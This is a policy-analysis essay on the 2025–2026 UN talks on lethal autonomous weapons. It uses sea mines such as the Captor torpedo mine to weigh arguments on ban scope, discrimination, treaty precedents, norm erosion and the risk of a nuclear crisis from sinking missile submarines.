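The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations. Governments instead gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

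No government appears to have raised sea mines publicly in these talks during 2025 or 2026. Mines will still be hard to exclude, because the group describes autonomous weapons by what they can do. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, even if a person had set the target's parameters. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, the chair recorded in September 2026 that a weapon still counts if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon picks objects within it. Captor worked that way, so on this reading it would count.

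People who want strict rules and people who want few of them both reason from weapons like these.

### Long service, little use in war

Crootof gives the fullest version of the argument that existing weapons make a total ban a mistake:

1. Armed forces already have weapons that select and attack targets on their own, including Chinese and Russian mines that launch torpedoes.
2. They use these weapons lawfully, and hardly anyone objects.
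3. If armed forces can use some weapons of a kind lawfully, the kind is not unlawful in itself.
4. A ban on the whole kind would therefore catch acceptable weapons, and governments would refuse to give them up.

Crootof lists eight features that help a weapons ban succeed and finds that only one, pressure from civil society, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. She still wants international regulation of these weapons soon.

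Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, cites Captor to support the claim that autonomous weapons have served lawfully. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he calls the mine's risk of attacking the wrong target "extremely low". He argues that there were no civilian objects underwater, that the mine ignored surface ships, and that friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

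The best reply is that a weapon can be in service without being used in combat. As far as is publicly known, no navy laid Captor in war. Work's two other examples of American weapons that searched for their own targets were never used in combat either. One was an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which began a radar search if it did not find its ship where the crew expected. The other was LOCAAS, a small flying munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high.

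A short record says very little about error. If a weapon has made $n$ independent attacks without a mistake, the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Ten attacks without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent. Captor has made no attacks in war, so the formula's upper limit is 100 per cent, and Captor's wartime record doesn't rule out any error rate.

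Work also cites eight decades of combat experience, but most of it comes from homing weapons that crews fired at targets they had chosen, and from air defences that crews supervised. Even with supervision, the air defences had serious accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Ordinary influence mines have been used far more than Captor, sometimes with scandalous results. In the summer of 1984, mines damaged more than a dozen merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Suez. British divers recovered a Soviet-made influence mine, and Western governments suspected that Libya had laid the field. Defenders of mines can fairly blame whoever mined a trade route, and if whether mines are acceptable depends on how people use them, that is a reason for rules on their use.

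A rule can cover a weapon without banning it, which people who call a rule "too broad" also overlook. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, would ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. In September 2025 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, likewise urged governments to keep the scope wide by not narrowing the draft's description further, and to write prohibitions and obligations within it. Captor targets vessels, so the ban on weapons that target people would not apply to it. Whether the other ban would apply depends on what counts as meaningful control. Nearly every mine in the world would be banned if people had to be able to intervene after laying it, but most could be allowed if careful limits set beforehand were enough.

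So the breadth objection has some force until campaigners say which they mean. Governments with large stocks of mines may try to have them excluded before then. In the Government of the Netherlands' speech *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's Dutch chair said that whether to include existing defensive systems was controversial, and the December draft left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later. The draft's wording could also exclude mines less openly. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) warned that the word "identify" might narrow the draft's scope. A contact mine does not identify anything, and a government could say that an influence mine only classifies.

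### Better sensors and wider use

Work also argues that more autonomy can help armed forces obey the law. He cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan, in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused, and people made most of the mistakes. He also cites the USS Vincennes, a cruiser whose overloaded commanders shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard.

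The argument, applied to mines, starts from the legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilian and neutral ships. A mine that sorts vessels by type does this better than a needle mine, which fires at any large hull, so it will sink fewer ferries. A rule that pushed navies back to needle mines would therefore make the sea more dangerous for the people it was meant to protect.

Existing law partly supports this. The 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, which are bombs that scatter many smaller ones, exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions. Two of the conditions are that each submunition can detect and engage a single target and can destroy itself if it finds none. The governments that wrote the treaty treated a sensor's ability to pick out one target as a reason to exempt a weapon.

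Work's evidence applies poorly to mines because he compares machines with tired or overloaded people, and nobody would have been watching a minefield anyway. The relevant comparison is between a selective mine and a crude one, and the selective mine is better. However, a vessel's class does not settle whether attacking it is lawful.

The stronger objection is that a navy which trusts its mines may lay them in places it would otherwise have left alone. If it laid crude mines, which fire at any vessel, only in a channel where 95 per cent of ships were lawful targets, one explosion in 20 would hit the wrong ship. If selective mines in the same channel fired at 90 per cent of targets and 1 per cent of other ships, fewer than one explosion in 1,000 would hit the wrong ship.

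Suppose the navy likes the selective mine enough to use it in a strait where only 5 ships in 100 are targets. By the formula for the hundred passing ships, 17 per cent of its explosions would hit the wrong vessel, more than three times the crude mine's rate in the better channel. The selective mine would match the crude mine's rate in that channel only if targets made up about 17 per cent of the strait's traffic. With fewer targets than that, a larger share of its explosions would hit the wrong vessel.

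The evidence on whether confidence widens use is mixed. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, think that access to armed drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some governments. By contrast, the Pentagon refused to field LOCAAS even though it attacked only targets that matched a stored library, and the Pentagon's concern grew with the search area and the length of the mission. No public record shows a navy laying more mines because its mines had become more selective, but few navies have laid their most selective mines at all.

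The argument from discrimination therefore holds for a given channel but weakens if the navy can choose another. A regulator who accepted the argument would want to assess the mine against the traffic it will meet before approving it. The Pentagon's directive already requires this for the weapons it covers.

### The mine treaties as a precedent

Those who want a treaty often start from mines too. The ICRC, in an appeal to governments, lists anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions among the weapons that treaties have successfully banned or restricted. The argument from that history goes as follows:

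1. A mine attacks whoever comes along, and nobody chooses the victim.
2. Governments restricted sea mines in 1907 and banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 for this reason.
3. Autonomous weapons also attack victims that nobody has chosen.
4. Governments therefore have the same reason to restrict them, and a method that has worked before.

The claim about governments' reasons is doubtful for sea mines. The 1907 convention's rules on duration, warning and clearance contain nothing about how a mine picks its victim, and nothing in the convention favours a mine that can tell a battleship from a liner. Its second article comes closest to addressing the choice of victim, by forbidding the laying of contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports if the sole object is to intercept merchant shipping. But that rule concerns the minelayer's purpose, and a navy could always claim to have had another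 one.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), contrasts the tight rules for contact mines with the lack of concern about human control of Captor. UNIDIR asks whether Captor escaped attention because it could not move far. It also states that the convention does not limit how long anchored mines may stay active. The convention gives no figure, but Article 3 does call on governments to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time".

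Such soft wording did little to restrain navies. Eleven years after the convention, the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway to stop German submarines. The U.S. Navy later planned a similar barrier using Captor.

The landmine treaty is a better precedent. It bans mines that explode because a person steps on them or comes near, but a soldier may still set off a similar charge by command. The ban therefore depends on who triggers the weapon. But it protects only people, and other rules cover mines designed for vehicles. A sea mine is closer to an anti-vehicle mine because it targets ships. The ICRC now draws a similar line for autonomous weapons. According to A News, it wants to ban those that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the others.

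The restrictions proposed for weapons that attack objects look much like the old rules for sea mines. The table compares limits that the GGE on LAWS proposed in December 2025 with existing sea-mine rules in the 1907 convention and the San Remo Manual.

| Proposed limit | Existing rule for sea mines | What a mine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One hour for drifting contact mines, an unspecified "limited time" for anchored ones | Sterilisation timer |
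| Geographical scope | Record positions and usually warn shipping | Accurate laying, short reach |
| Types of target | Only the general duty to attack military objectives | Firing rules for each class |
| Number of engagements | None | One shot, unless the limit applies to the whole field |
| Timely deactivation or self-deactivation | Harmless once it breaks loose or the navy loses control | Remote link or timer |

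A rule written with drones in mind, such as the limit on engagements, could easily fail to restrain mines. Each Captor attacks only once, so it would comply automatically, but a barrier of 500 could make 500 attacks. Drafters would have to specify whether the limit applies to each mine or to the whole minefield. Under the same draft, deactivation "and/or" a self-deactivating mechanism would be enough, so a mine with no communications link could comply with a timer alone.

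The group revised this text before adopting its report in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final version keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of war but drops references to design and development. This weakens the text for mines, because engineers settle most of what a mine can do, including whether it can receive a signal, years before planners decide how to use it.

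Sea-mine law is a precedent for limiting where and when autonomous weapons operate, but it offers almost no support for requiring a person to choose each target.

### Did mining lower the standard?

Bode and Huelss worry that treaties may come too late to affect norms, which they define as standards of what people regard as appropriate. They hold that norms grow out of what armed forces repeatedly do, as well as out of law and public debate. Armed forces have been adding automated functions to weapons for years while diplomats argued over definitions. Practice may therefore settle how much human control people expect before any government has openly defended that level of control.

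Their evidence comes from other weapons, particularly drones. To apply the argument to sea mines, one would have to show that people once expected more control over mines than they do now, and that accepted practice lowered that expectation.

Mines that choose their targets have been widely and quietly accepted. The Pentagon's directive exempts mines in a single word. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had been required to go through the directive's senior review. This proves little about mines, since Captor was already out of service and Hammerhead's contract was still two years away. The most telling sign is that for decades nobody debated whether a torpedo mine was under proper human control, and writers now cite the lack of debate as evidence that it was.

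It is hard to find an earlier, higher standard of human control that mining abandoned. Some nineteenth-century harbour defences used mines that an operator fired from the shore, but navies were laying contact mines in the same period. Governments accepted the contact mine in 1907 after open argument, in which Britain pressed for tighter limits and Germany resisted. Captor did not remove a person from the process either. The older Mk 56 already attacked submarines without a human decision, and Captor at least rejected surface ships. The Navy also tried to add remote control, and its reasons for giving up the project do not seem to have included a belief that control was unimportant.

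Norms can also tighten. Armies used anti-personnel landmines for most of the twentieth century with little protest, but in 1997 more than 100 governments signed a treaty banning them.

Mining practice therefore supports part of the argument, since it shows that a weapon can escape scrutiny for decades simply because it belongs to a familiar category. It does not show that the standard fell, because the standard for mines was low from the start.

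Human control could still weaken if governments apply the standard they accept for mines to weapons that move. The owner of an armed underwater vehicle that waits on the seabed for three months and then goes hunting could point out that it resembles Captor in most respects. In September Türkiye said that references to human control should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Bangladesh told the same session that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets", according to the transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A mine without a communications link could meet Bangladesh's standard only if its owners already knew which vessel was coming.

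### Few civilians, poor communications, slow targets

Some of what makes mines tolerable is particular to the sea and would not apply on land. Work is right that there are few civilians under the water. UNIDIR accepts that most of the ocean is empty but points out that the places worth fighting over are crowded, such as the Red Sea and the disputed parts of the South China Sea. Civilian traffic is also growing below the surface, with survey vehicles, cables and seabed machinery. New kinds of underwater vehicle may appear faster than navies can record their signatures, and a mine already moored cannot receive the new recordings. Most of these vehicles carry no crew, so a mistake would more often destroy equipment than kill people, but a torpedo that strayed upward into a ferry could kill its passengers.

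Poor communications cause the harder problem. A mine that never transmits is difficult to find, but it also cannot receive a signal that the war has ended. UNIDIR remarks that the quality that makes such weapons most useful also causes the most concern.

Ireland made a related point in September, arguing that an operator's assessment of the targets degrades the longer a system operates. If there is a 5 per cent chance each week of something that would make the planners want the minefield gone, such as a ceasefire or a change in who uses the strait, the chance that it has happened is about 20 per cent after 30 days and 73 per cent after 180 days. A rule for weapons that cannot receive orders should therefore set its strictest limits on how long they operate, since a timer is the one form of control that needs no signal.

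Slow targets make human control easier. Crews let air defences fire automatically because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers ten kilometres in 33 seconds. A submarine at 10 knots takes 32 minutes, so the usual justification for autonomy in air defence doesn't apply, and whether a person can approve each shot depends on the communications link. Regulators could reasonably require such approval off a navy's own harbour, where a cable can run ashore, as some harbour mines did more than a century ago, but in the middle of an ocean the same rule would in effect ban these mines.

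### Sinking a nuclear-armed submarine

The gravest mistake a torpedo mine could make is to sink a submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles, and doing so would break no rule on protecting civilians. At least six countries have these submarines, which exist so that an enemy cannot destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Britain and France each have four and normally keep only one or two on patrol, so a single torpedo could destroy either country's entire deployed force.

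A mine that attacks any submarine would also attack missile submarines. Stored signatures might help it reject them, but missile submarines are among the quietest vessels at sea and the hardest to record, and they often share machinery with other submarines in the same navy. Britain's missile submarines, for example, have the same type of reactor as its newest attack submarines. The planned Captor barrier had this problem, because in the 1970s the Soviet Yankee class had to pass the gaps near Iceland to bring its missiles within range of most American cities. No public account says that Captor would have let it through.

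If one in ten of the submarines crossing a mine barrier carries nuclear missiles, and the barrier sinks five submarines, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them was a missile submarine. The side that lost it could not easily tell whether the enemy had meant to destroy its nuclear forces or had laid the barrier against attack submarines and sunk a missile submarine by mistake. It might not even know that a mine caused the loss. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in 2000 after one of its own torpedoes exploded, senior Russian officers spent months blaming a collision with a foreign submarine.

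The victim might also belong to a country outside the war. UNIDIR warns that an accidental attack during a period of tension could provoke retaliation and start a wider conflict. It adds that governments can see much less of what happens underwater than of troop movements on land.

In war, an enemy's missile submarine is a lawful target, so a mine could attack one in full compliance with the law of war and still set off a nuclear crisis. The talks are badly placed to deal with this because, according to Human Rights Watch, the September report narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to the law of war alone. The San Remo Manual adds slightly to the problem, because mines that attack only submarines come closest to qualifying for its exception to the duty to warn. A public warning would reduce a barrier's surprise, but it would give the captain of a missile submarine a chance to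 stay away.
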